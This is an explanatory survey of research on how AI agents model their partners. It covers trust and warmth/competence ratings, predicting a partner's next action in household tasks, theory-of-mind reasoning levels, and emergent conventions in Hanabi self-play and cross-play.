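A program's inner workings can also reveal what it wants when its actions don't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think his hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is strong. She wants to win if her program estimates her odds from the cards and calls when the odds are good, but she wants to lose if it estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when the odds are bad. An observer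 has to be sure, however, that each variable represents what its name suggests. Similarly, someone probing a kitchen agent has to show that the agent uses the pattern the probe finds.

An agent can sometimes act without knowing whether its partner is unwilling or unable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an AI system might do in a new situation, given every model of the world that is consistent with its past behaviour. If all the explanations that fit a partner's past behaviour predict the same action, the agent can plan around that action. For example, if they all predict that the partner will leave a payment bug unfixed, the agent could give the work to someone else. To change what the partner does, the agent needs the right explanation, because a tutorial will not help a partner that lacks permission to fix the bug.

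### Trust as two beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, made a similar point about trust. Economists often treated trust as an estimate of how likely another person is to do something. Castelfranchi and Falcone replied that this probability rests on separate beliefs, chiefly that the other is competent to do the task and that they are willing to. They proposed a formula for the degree of trust:

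trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the partner has access to the files. Willingness is the product of the belief that the partner intends to do the task and the belief that it will not change its mind.

Suppose two partners have access to the files they need. An agent rates the first at 0.9 for ability and 0.4 for willingness, and the second at 0.4 for ability and 0.9 for willingness. Multiplying the ratings gives a trust score of 0.36 for each, but the first partner needs a reason to do the work, while the second needs training or an easier task. The agent might also accept a risk with one partner that it would not accept with the other.

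The formula treats the factors as independent, but in practice they may not be. For example, a partner that often fails may become less willing to try. Castelfranchi and Falcone's main argument doesn't depend on multiplying the factors, and they still argue against reducing trust to something simpler in their 2020 handbook chapter, *Trust*.

### Rating a partner's warmth and competence

In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) give language-model agents a partner model with a similar division. Their method, ETI, uses two dimensions, warmth and competence, from research on how people judge one another. Warmth covers goal alignment, collaboration, trustworthiness and maliciousness, while competence covers ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency.

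After each interaction, a language model reads a summary of the goals, actions, messages and results. It rates the partner from 1 to 7 on each trait and briefly notes the evidence. The system then adds this profile to the agent's context and instructs the agent to use it when making decisions. The method needs no training.

The definitions try to separate goal alignment from ability because people tend to judge someone uncooperative as incompetent too. Goal alignment is whether the partner made choices that served the shared objective, whether or not they succeeded. Ability is whether the partner carried out the actions it chose, whether or not they were good choices.

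### Games that show the attempt

To check the ratings, Abdurahman and colleagues used two simple games with scripted partners. In Stag Hunt, each player hunts a stag or a hare. An agent that chooses the hare always earns 2. An agent that chooses the stag earns 5 if its partner also chooses the stag and succeeds, and nothing otherwise.

Two probabilities define each partner. Its "warmth" is the chance that it chooses the cooperative action, hunting the stag, and its "competence" is the chance that it carries out its choice. An unable partner goes after the stag and fails, while an unwilling one chases the hare. An agent that chose the stag earns zero in both cases, but it can also see its partner's choice, so it can tell whether the partner was unwilling or unable.

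The other game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can stay silent or testify against the other. Silence is the cooperative choice. Here too, a scripted partner could fail to carry out its choice, which changed both players' payoffs.

Qwen3-8B, a small language model, played 50 rounds against each partner, with 25 runs per setting. Each of the partner's two probabilities was 0 or 1 in the basic version and 0.15 or 0.85 in the noisy version. The comparison agent saw the same history and had instructions to reason about it, but did not write a profile. In every round, the researchers asked each agent whether its partner was cooperative and whether it was competent. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

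| Game and trait | Overall: no profile | Overall: ETI | Noisy: no profile | Noisy: ETI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stag Hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

In Stag Hunt, the agents could already judge their partners' competence, so writing a profile helped them almost entirely in judging cooperation. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the profile made a large difference, but the agents were still not good at recognising cooperation. Half of the partners were cooperative, so an agent that called every partner cooperative would score 0.67 on the usual version of the recognition measure.

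Agents with profiles also earned more. In Stag Hunt, their payoff fell 15% short of the best possible, compared with 65% for agents without profiles. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shortfall was 78% with profiles and 135% without.

The accuracy scores are better evidence than the higher earnings that ETI can tell unwilling partners from unable ones, because the earnings do not show that making this distinction helped. In Stag Hunt, the best move with either kind of partner is to chase the hare. An agent can learn this by noticing that chasing the stag never succeeds, without knowing why. In the researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best move depends only on the partner's competence. The agent should testify against a competent partner and stay silent with an incompetent one, whether or not the partner cooperates.

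### Reusing a profile

Agents that work together repeatedly would benefit most from a partner profile they could reuse in later tasks. Abdurahman and colleagues tested this by writing a profile over 25 rounds and then starting a new game against a partner with the same traits. The agent had the old profile, which stayed fixed, but no record of the earlier rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with a fixed profile scored 0.78 on recognising cooperation, agents that kept updating their profile scored 0.74, and agents without a profile scored 0.43. In Stag Hunt, the scores were 0.70, 0.79 and 0.52 respectively. A fixed profile helped most in the early rounds, because profiles written from scratch often took about 25 rounds to become accurate.

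Profiles also carried over from one game to the other, though better in one direction. A profile from Stag Hunt gave a score of 0.70 for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, about the same as a profile written during the game. Using a prisoner's dilemma profile in Stag Hunt gave 0.59, only a little better than the 0.52 without a profile.

When a partner's traits changed after 25 rounds, profiles could hinder agents. In Stag Hunt, agents with profiles scored 0.59 on the partner's new level of competence, while agents without them scored 0.71. After a cooperative partner stopped cooperating, agents often kept proposing the stag for several rounds, citing old evidence. Agents are prompted for dominant patterns rather than isolated events, which makes their ratings steadier in noisy games but slower to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with profiles still did better after the change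 than those without.

### Gains in larger teams

The researchers also tested ETI on MultiAgentBench, where teams write code, draft research proposals, bargain and play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them. They used Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini and ran each scenario 100 times. They report that task performance improved by 3 to 29% and coordination by 6 to 42%, though not every score improved. In one of the two coding set-ups, for example, Qwen's task score fell from 57.4 without profiles to 56.8 with its own profiles.

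The content of the profiles probably mattered, not just the extra text in the prompt or the reminder to think about others. GPT-4o-mini's villagers won 26% of Werewolf games without profiles, 32% with profiles they wrote themselves and 44% with profiles written by Qwen. GPT-4o-mini gave most partners mildly positive ratings, whereas Qwen used more of the scale.

Stronger models seem to benefit less from ETI. In preliminary tests, o3's villagers already won 99% of games without profiles, and ETI mainly improved coordination scores. ETI also roughly doubled the text that agents processed in the research task and in one of the coding set-ups, because the agents talked to each other more.

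### What warmth leaves out

In the two games, warmth is a fixed chance of cooperating. It describes how a partner tends to behave, but not what the partner wants. A player may chase the hare because it prefers a safe reward, because it expects its partner to fail, or because someone has told it to. A warmth of 0.15 describes all three players, even though they would respond differently if the rewards or their orders changed.

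The paper prints a profile of a scripted partner that was competent and usually chose the hare. The model gave it 2 for goal alignment, 1 for collaboration and 1 for maliciousness, and explained that the partner acted from self-interest and not to sabotage the hunt. The low ratings describe the partner's choices well, but the motive is made up, since the partner was a program with no wants that picked actions at random with set probabilities. An agent that treated this explanation as fact might offer such a partner a better deal, which could not change the partner's behavior.

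Werewolf comes closer to testing intention, because the werewolves have a different goal from the villagers. On the seven-point scale, villagers averaged 0.75 points higher than werewolves on trustworthiness and 0.73 points lower on maliciousness, so the ratings contain some information about hidden goals. But the agents know in advance that there are two sides and what each wants, so they only have to work out who is on which side. In the research task, where nobody had a reason to sabotage the work, GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave its partners raised maliciousness ratings. Agents that read obstruction as hostility make the same error.

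Agents in ordinary teamwork rarely have such a list of possible goals. *CollabSim* (2026) measured how closely language-model agents' accounts of a shared task agreed. In three of four tasks, they agreed most about the state of the task and least about what their partners intended. The gap between the two was 0.004 in a trading game where both players could see each other's limited options, and 0.056 and 0.053 in two tasks that depended on private information.

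The coding agent that avoids the payment files has private information of this kind, because its user has put those files off limits. Under ETI's definitions, it would probably get a low rating for goal alignment, because leaving the bug does not serve the team's objective, but it might get a high one for trustworthiness, which includes keeping commitments. A teammate could not learn about the user's restriction from either rating. The note of evidence beside the ratings could include it, but only if the coding agent had mentioned it.

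## Predicting what a partner will do next

Two agents that share a job may duplicate work or each leave a part to the other. Predicting each other's next action before choosing their own might help them avoid this, but experiments from 2026 had mixed results. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) asked language models for such predictions during household tasks, and the teams nearly always did worse. Other researchers built prediction into their agents differently and found that teams improved, mostly in small cooperative games.

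### Housework without messages

Szlatincsán and colleagues used PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes. One task is to put a candle and a candle holder on a table in the living room and move a plant to the same table. Two agents, a "robot" and a "human", do each task together, and the same language model plans for both. They know the rooms and furniture but have to find the objects. Either can fetch and carry, but only the "human" can clean, fill or pour things and switch appliances on and off. The agents cannot send messages, so each has to judge what the other is doing from what it sees.

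At each decision, the planner writes brief reasoning and chooses an action, such as exploring a room or moving a cup to a table. An action usually takes many steps of simulated time. The two agents rarely finish their actions at the same time, so one usually chooses its next action while the other is still carrying one out.

The researchers varied three factors independently:

- Seeing the partner: when both agents were in the same room, each received a short description of what the other was visibly doing, such as walking in the hallway or picking up an apple. It also learned about any objects the other could see at that moment.
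- Sharing knowledge of objects: when the agents were in the same room, their records of where things were merged automatically. The merged record did not indicate which agent had contributed what.
- Predicting: the planner had to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The researchers ran each of the resulting eight combinations on 1,000 tasks with four planners: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a compressed version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and DeepSeek V3.2. None of these is among the strongest current models.

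### What seeing and sharing changed

The table shows the effect of adding one kind of information at a time, without prediction. Wasted effort is the ratio of unnecessary object moves to all actions.

| Planner | Wasted effort, no extra information | Wasted effort, seeing the partner | Steps, no extra information | Steps, sharing object knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 4,214 | 4,914 |
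| Llama 70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 3,056 | 3,041 |
| Gemini | 44.3% | 33.0% | 4,118 | 3,081 |
| DeepSeek | 38.2% | 28.1% | 3,857 | 2,951 |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every planner. An agent that sees its partner carrying the candle can look for the plant. Sharing object knowledge cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, since an agent no longer had to search rooms its partner had already searched, but it barely changed how often these two planners finished the task correctly.

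Sharing object knowledge without seeing the partner lowered the smallest planner's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. With both kinds of information, the rate was 62.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the planner went after objects its partner was handling because its records showed the objects appearing and moving but gave no sign of the partner's involvement. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

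Knowing where everything is does not stop two agents from choosing the same object. The researchers also gave the Llama planners complete, constantly updated knowledge of every object. The 70B planner then needed 43% fewer steps, but its lowest rate of wasted effort was still 31.5%, compared with 36.5% when the agents had to search. Good predictions should prevent much of this duplication.

### Prediction lowered success

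Requiring a prediction reduced the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The table shows the results with the least and the most information available.

| Planner | No extra information: without prediction | With prediction | Seeing and sharing: without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 60.9% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | 76.0% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 72.8% |
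| Gemini | 80.4% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek | 82.3% | 75.2% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

The exception was Llama 8B with shared object knowledge alone, where success rose by 1.9 points. The researchers ran each combination only once, so this or any other single difference of a few points might be due to chance. But if prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result as lopsided as 15 to 1 would occur only about once in 2,000 experiments.

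The planners mentioned their partner more often when given the instruction, in 55 to 100% of their decisions compared with 10 to 53% without it. The trouble may be that they acted on guesses. In an example from the candle task, an agent predicted that its partner would search the living room, so it went to search the kitchen. This divides the work sensibly if the guess is right. But if an agent leaves the plant because it expects its partner to fetch it, and the partner does something else, neither agent fetches the plant.

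Two results fit this account. First, prediction lowered wasted effort in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents got in each other's way less often while finishing fewer tasks. Second, prediction lowered DeepSeek's success rate by less as the predictions improved. With no extra information, its robot named the type of the partner's action correctly 27.9% of the time, and prediction lowered success by 7.1 points. With both kinds of information, it was right 49.0% of the time, and prediction lowered success by 2.4 points. The Llama planners did not show this pattern.

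The instruction may also have done harm in ways unrelated to the guesses. It came with a list of everything the partner could do, which made the prompt longer. It also required planners to fit reasoning about two agents into the maximum of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) they could write per decision.

### Recognising an action and anticipating the next one

Szlatincsán and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways. Under lenient scoring, a prediction counts as correct if it matches either what the partner is doing now or what the partner does next. Under strict scoring, it must match what the partner does next.

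Suppose the partner is carrying a cup to a table. The other agent sees it walking through the living room and predicts that it will go to the table. Lenient scoring counts this as correct because the partner is already going to the table. Strict scoring counts it as wrong because the partner's next action is to put the cup down. Lenient scoring partly allows for agents choosing actions at different times, but it also gives an agent credit for describing what its partner is already doing.

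Much of the planners' apparent foresight was of this kind. Strict scoring lowered their accuracy in naming the type of action by 36.5% on average. Accuracy for the best robot, run by Llama 70B with both kinds of information, fell from 55.5% to 35.4%. That robot named the action with all its details, such as which object went where, only 23.2% of the time.

The tests with complete object knowledge separate recognition from anticipation more clearly. When the Llama 70B agents could also see each other, their lenient scores rose by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the human, but their strict scores fell by 0.3 and 2.8 points. Seeing the partner helped them say what it was doing but not what it would do next. The best strict scores in these tests were only 43.8% and 45.9%. Requiring predictions still lowered success in all four comparisons, though by only 1.6 and 0.6 points in the two with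 Llama 70B.

DeepSeek completed the most tasks, but with no extra information, its robot predicted its partner's actions less accurately than Llama 8B's robot did.

### Learning from a partner's actual thoughts

The household planners had to put their predictions into words. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOM2VEC* that words are poorly suited to this, because a sentence tends to commit an agent to one guess, while a list of numbers can keep several possibilities open. In their method, ToM2Vec, a language model produces ten such lists, called continuous tokens, before it starts to reason in words. The model feeds each list back in as input, as it would a word, so its later reasoning and choice of action can draw on all ten.

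The training uses two copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, as agent and partner. The partner first writes out its private reasoning about what to do. The researchers divide this reasoning into eight chunks and record the model's hidden state in the middle of each chunk, as well as at the beginning and end of the whole text. These ten lists of numbers, z₁ to z₁₀, are the targets. The agent sees only what its own role allows and has to produce ten lists, ẑ₁ to ẑ₁₀, that match them. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

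L = 1 − (1/10) × [cos(ẑ₁, z₁) + ... + cos(ẑ₁₀, z₁₀)]

The cosine (cos) is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so an average cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.2. The agent gets no reward for doing well at the task. After training, it produces the ten lists from its own view, without the partner's thoughts.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested ToM2Vec in Overcooked and several other games. In a negotiation game, several parties with private preferences have to agree on a deal. In Decrypto, one player gives clues to a secret code, a teammate decodes them, and an opponent tries to intercept the code. In Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. In the other two games, a pair of agents corners an opponent or escapes from one. The table compares ToM2Vec with the untrained model, the same model prompted to reason about its partner, and a version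 trained to summarize the partner's reasoning in words.

| Game | Untrained | Prompted | Trained in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Decrypto, wins as decoder | 10.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, wins as interceptor | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
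| Capture, success rate | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Escape, success rate | 75% | 75% | 67% | 92% |

The Overcooked result is the most convincing. Over 30 games in each of three kitchens, ToM2Vec was significantly better than other methods in 16 of 18 comparisons. The other results are weaker. The paper's main text describes the higher rate of deals as significant, but none of the five comparisons in its statistical tests reaches the usual 5% threshold. In Decrypto and Hanabi, ToM2Vec clearly beat the untrained model but was not significantly better than the version trained in words. The capture and escape figures come from only six and twelve games.

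The trained agent also worked better with partners it had not met in training. In Overcooked, replacing the untrained Qwen agent with the trained one raised the average score by 17.3 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the partner and by 8.3 points with a small Gemma 4 model from Google. What the agent learned from a copy of itself therefore also helped it work with partners that don't reason exactly as it does.

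The researchers also tested whether the agent knew more about its partner by asking it six-option multiple-choice questions at various points in Overcooked games. It predicted the partner's next move with 64.0% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 62.3% on the partner's current subtask, and from 41.7% to 52.3% on what the partner thought the agent was doing. In another test, a partner started halfway between the onions and the dishes. As the partner walked towards the dishes, the agent's continuous tokens made reasoning about fetching a dish more likely and reasoning about fetching an onion less likely.

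The experiments did not include an agent trained to match its own thoughts instead of its partner's. Such an agent would have had the same practice and the same ten extra steps of computation. Without that comparison, the experiments cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning about the partner.

### How deeply a partner reasons

An agent that predicts its partner may be working with a partner that is predicting it in turn. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define levels of such reasoning:

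- A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and does not predict its choice.
- A level-1 agent assumes that its partner is at level 0, predicts what it will do, and chooses the action that goes best with that.
- A level-2 agent assumes that its partner is at level 1, and so expects the partner to be adjusting to it.

An agent at level k responds to what a level k − 1 partner would do. The researchers stopped at level 2 because studies suggest that people rarely reason beyond that level.

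Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor just wide enough for them to pass. Both are on the window side, and each can stay there or move to the door side. They pass if exactly one of them moves. A level-0 robot stays on the window side. A level-1 robot expects the other to stay, so it moves. A level-2 robot expects the other to move, so it stays.

| | Level 0 (stays) | Level 1 (steps across) | Level 2 (stays) |
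|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (stays) | collide | pass | collide |
| Level 1 (steps across) | pass | collide | pass |
| Level 2 (stays) | collide | pass | collide |

The robots pass each other only when their reasoning levels differ by one. Two level-1 robots both step to the door side and collide there. Deeper reasoning does not solve the problem, since two level-2 robots collide just as two level-0 robots do.

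Mu and colleagues found the same pattern with agents that ran on Llama 3.3 70B and were instructed to reason at a fixed level. They repeated each pairing 30 times. In one game, both agents scored five points whenever they chose different options, for a maximum of 75 over 15 rounds. When agents could remember only the previous round, every pair one level apart scored 75 and every other pair scored 0. In two games about crossing a small grid without blocking each other, pairs one level apart needed six to eight steps on average, while the other pairs needed at least 23 and often reached the limit of 30. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one level apart averaged 44 to 51 steps and the rest averaged 84 to 100.

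An agent usually does not know its partner's level, so Mu and colleagues built an agent that estimates it. At every step, the agent predicts what a partner at each of the three levels would do, then checks which predictions were right. In one version, called Hedge, each level starts with a weight of 1, and each wrong prediction multiplies that level's weight by 0.37. The agent then picks a level at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and responds to the action it predicts for a partner at that level.

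If the other robot in the corridor steps across, the predictions for levels 0 and 2 are wrong, and level 1 has 58% of the total weight. If it stays, levels 0 and 2 have 42% each and level 1 has 16%. The agent cannot tell levels 0 and 2 apart, but it does not need to, because stepping across is the right response to both.

A second version, "follow the leader", always uses the level with the fewest wrong predictions so far. With partners at a fixed level, both versions did almost as well as an agent that started one level apart from its partner. They scored 70 to 75 points in the 15-round game and needed 44 to 58 steps in Overcooked. But two follow-the-leader agents paired together scored 0 in the 15-round game, probably because the identical agents revised their estimates in the same way at the same time. Two Hedge agents averaged 64 to 68 points, because their random choices let them act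 differently from each other.

Depth matters less when several responses would work. The researchers repeated the 15-round game with three options instead of two and made the model's choices more random. Pairs one level apart then scored 47 to 74 points, while other pairs scored 35 to 66. The method also helped only a little when Sivakumaran and colleagues used it with Qwen3-8B in Overcooked, where the average score rose from 94.7 to 98.9.

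The estimated level does not describe what the partner wants. All the partners shared the agent's goal, and the agent labelled even a simple planning program as mostly level 0. In the corridor, a robot with orders to stay on the window side would look like one at level 0 or 2. The agent would respond correctly by stepping across, without learning about the orders.

### From a correct prediction to a useful action

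An agent can also predict its partner correctly and still choose badly. *Position* (2024) argues that theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken. It distinguishes the ability to predict another agent ("literal" theory of mind) from the ability to adapt to it ("functional" theory of mind). Most tests measure only prediction. Some language models predicted well in simple cases but still failed to adapt.

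*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early failure to adapt to a partner. In one game, two players earn more if they choose the same option, but each has a different favourite. OpenAI's GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite when its partner alternated between the two options. Those choices alone do not show whether GPT-4 missed the pattern or saw it and failed to act on it.

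In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents in the cooking game Overcooked correctly identify a partner's current job but fail to adapt to it. In an open kitchen, ProAgent, an existing language-model planner, identified the job correctly 78% of the time. But in 41% of the decisions measured, it identified the job correctly and still started or continued a job that did not fit, such as fetching a plate when its partner was already doing so. The researchers' own agent identified the partner's job 79% of the time but failed to adapt in only 20% of decisions.

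The agents differed mainly in when they reconsidered their plans. Goel and colleagues' agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each job its partner may be doing. If it assigns one job a high probability and the partner then does something unlikely for that job, the agent stops what it is doing and prompts the language model for a new plan.

The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the average reward was 1,080 without the posterior, 1,190 when the posterior was only included in the language model's prompt, 1,405 when it only triggered new plans, and 1,533 when it did both. These are averages over 20 games whose results varied widely, so the exact order is uncertain. In two other settings, the trigger did not help. In the open kitchen, the full method interrupted the agent's work only twice per game. An agent that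 made a new plan every ten steps earned about as much (1,490) but was interrupted 43 times.

This agent succeeded by recognising its partner's current job, which would not count as a prediction under strict scoring. The household planners also benefited from seeing what their partner was doing. To divide work, it may often be enough to know what a partner is doing now and react quickly.

### Which explanations the evidence supports

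Part of the disagreement arises because the household planners were only instructed to predict, while the ToM2Vec agents were trained. With the same model in the same kitchens, an instruction raised the Overcooked score by 1.7 points, training in words raised it by 2.9, and ToM2Vec raised it by 12.0. But the lack of training does not explain why prediction made housework worse, because the instruction alone lowered the Overcooked score in only one of the three kitchens and raised it on average. Training is also not essential, since Mu and colleagues' agents improved without it.

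Model strength does not explain the disagreement in any simple way. DeepSeek, the best household planner, had the largest single loss from predicting, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B gained from ToM2Vec. However, none of these experiments used one of today's strongest models to make the predictions, since GPT-5.4 took part only as a partner.

The version trained in words also had access to the partner's thoughts during training but improved little, so access alone was not enough. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not report a version of ToM2Vec trained without those thoughts, so whether it needs them is unknown. When they told an untrained agent what its partner actually intended and would do next, its average score rose from 94.7 to 117.7, a larger gain than any method achieved. A language model can therefore make good use of a correct prediction in words. Xie and colleagues found something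 similar in hide-and-seek when they told GPT-5.4 what its opponent actually believed.

The accuracy an agent needs from a prediction depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that leaving a job to the partner saves 10 steps if the partner does it and wastes 30 if nobody does. Relying on the prediction then saves steps on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time. At 35%, roughly the best strict score in the ordinary household tasks, the agent loses 16 steps on average. But in the corridor, a robot that ignores its partner will collide with it if the partner does the same, so the robot has little to lose by guessing.

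The household tasks also differ from the games in ways that make prediction harder. An average house had about 12 rooms and 56 pieces of furniture, and an agent might not discover a mistake until a long action had ended. In the games, the agents chose among a few moves and usually saw the result at once. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent also scored its own predictions, which the household planners were not instructed to do.

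These differences occur together, and nobody has run the same method on both kinds of task, so we cannot tell from the experiments which difference matters most. Giving the household planners their partner's true next action would at least test whether accuracy matters. If success rose, wrong predictions would be the likely cause of the losses. If it still fell, the cause would more likely be the longer prompts or how the planners use predictions.

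## Partners that adapt to each other

A fixed partner gets easier to model with every observation. The kitchen agents' estimates improved with more evidence because their partners' speeds stayed the same. A partner that is also learning changes while the agent observes it, partly because of what the agent does. Suppose one colleague in the storeroom notices that the other leaves half the heavy boxes, and starts lifting them early to save time. The other finds fewer heavy boxes waiting and gets out of the habit of lifting them. The first colleague now sees a partner who never lifts heavy boxes, partly because the first started lifting them early.

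In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain that an agent's expected reward depends on both its own policy and the other agent's current policy. When the other agent learns, the same action can lead to a different reward, and observations of the other agent's earlier behaviour become outdated. The other agent also learns from the first agent's actions, so the first agent can influence how the other agent's policy changes.

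### A card game with too few hints

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see their partners' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a stack for each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card in the stacks, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all of one partner's cards that match. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and each discard restores one. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses three lives.

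Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to tell players the colour and number of every card they need to play. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than it literally says. A partner would have little reason to point out a single red card unless it were playable, so the player who receives that hint can play the card without knowing its number. Even beginners infer their partner's intention this way during their first game.

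### How a hint becomes a private code

Agents can learn to give hints extra meaning through self-play, without reasoning about intentions. In self-play, an agent trains for millions of games with the same partner, usually a copy of itself. Suppose early in training one agent happens to hint "blue" slightly more often when its partner's first card is useless. The partner then does slightly better by discarding its first card after a blue hint, so training makes that response more common. The hint becomes a better way to get a useless first card discarded, so training makes the hint more common too. Eventually "blue" means "discard your first card", whichever card is blue.

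The link between blue and this meaning is arbitrary, and another pair may give blue a different meaning. In one trained pair that Bard and colleagues examined, players discarded their fourth card after 37 to 45% of colour hints, compared with 10% of turns overall. Another agent used different colours to indicate which card to play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found an agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from a separate training run understood the hint as "play your second card".

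Suppose these two are paired and the fifth colour is blue. The partner holds a red 1, a green 4, a blue 3 and two other cards that aren't blue. The team has already played a red 1 but no green cards. The agent hints "blue".

| Who receives the hint | What it understands | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A player who takes hints literally | The third card is blue and the others are not | Nothing yet |
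| The agent's training partner | Discard the first card | The useless red 1 goes and the team regains a token |
| The partner from the other pair | Play the second card | The green 4 doesn't fit and the team loses a life |

Each agent has a good model of the partner it trained with but applies that model to a stranger. The agent that gave the hint can see the mistake, but its weights no longer change and it has never had to recover from such a misunderstanding, so it may well give the same hint again. Three such mistakes end the game with no points.

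### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Researchers measure the problem by comparing self-play scores with cross-play scores, which agents get with partners from separate training runs. Bard and colleagues took the ten best agents from 50 runs of one method. Each scored 20 or more with its own partner, but scores fell sharply, in some cases to almost zero, when the agents were paired with each other. For SAD, the leading method a year later, Hu and colleagues measured scores of 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

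Their remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the colours separately for each agent in every training game. One agent's "blue" may reach its partner as "green", so a code that depends on a particular colour cannot form. Formally, the method looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² that maximises

the average over all relabellings φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where J is the team's expected score and φ(π²) is the partner's policy with the colours relabelled.

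In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but two agents trained separately this way match only one time in nine. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that two strangers can single out without agreeing beforehand.

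In Hanabi, Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score to 15.32. Training the agents to predict whether their cards were playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and using both methods raised it to 22.07, compared with 24.06 in self-play. The agent trained with both methods also averaged 15.75 points with 20 members of a board game club, while a self-play agent averaged 9.15. Other-Play shuffles the colours during training, but agents can still develop codes that don't depend on which colour is named. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that Other-Play can have several equally good solutions that don't work with one another.

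Agents trained by the same method now understand one another almost perfectly. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) give agents a large training bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, which discourages them from committing to an arbitrary code. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy.

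In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested such agents with other kinds of partner, including bots trained on human games and a bot that follows conventions published by a community of human players.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With bots trained on human games | With the bot using published conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
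| Network, standard training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Network, high unpredictability bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program, conventions supplied | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

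The bonus almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play, but it didn't help with human-like partners. A high cross-play score may therefore mean only that one training method always leads to the same convention. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that changing details of the code hardly mattered for Other-Play in Yokai, another card game. Agents averaged 4.85 points with partners from different versions of the code and 4.89 with partners from the same version. All of these agents used Other-Play, so the result doesn't extend to partners trained by other methods.

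### Agreeing on conventions in writing or during play

Language models with coding tools wrote the programs in the table. Each model had two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi and could test it only in self-play. The finished program played without further help from the model. When Claude had the bot's published conventions in writing, its program scored almost as well with the bot as the bot does with itself (21.05). The network in the last row, which trained in self-play while also learning to match a program's moves, did even better. These agents had the bot's conventions from the document before the first game, so they did not have to learn that part of the partner model by watching the bot.

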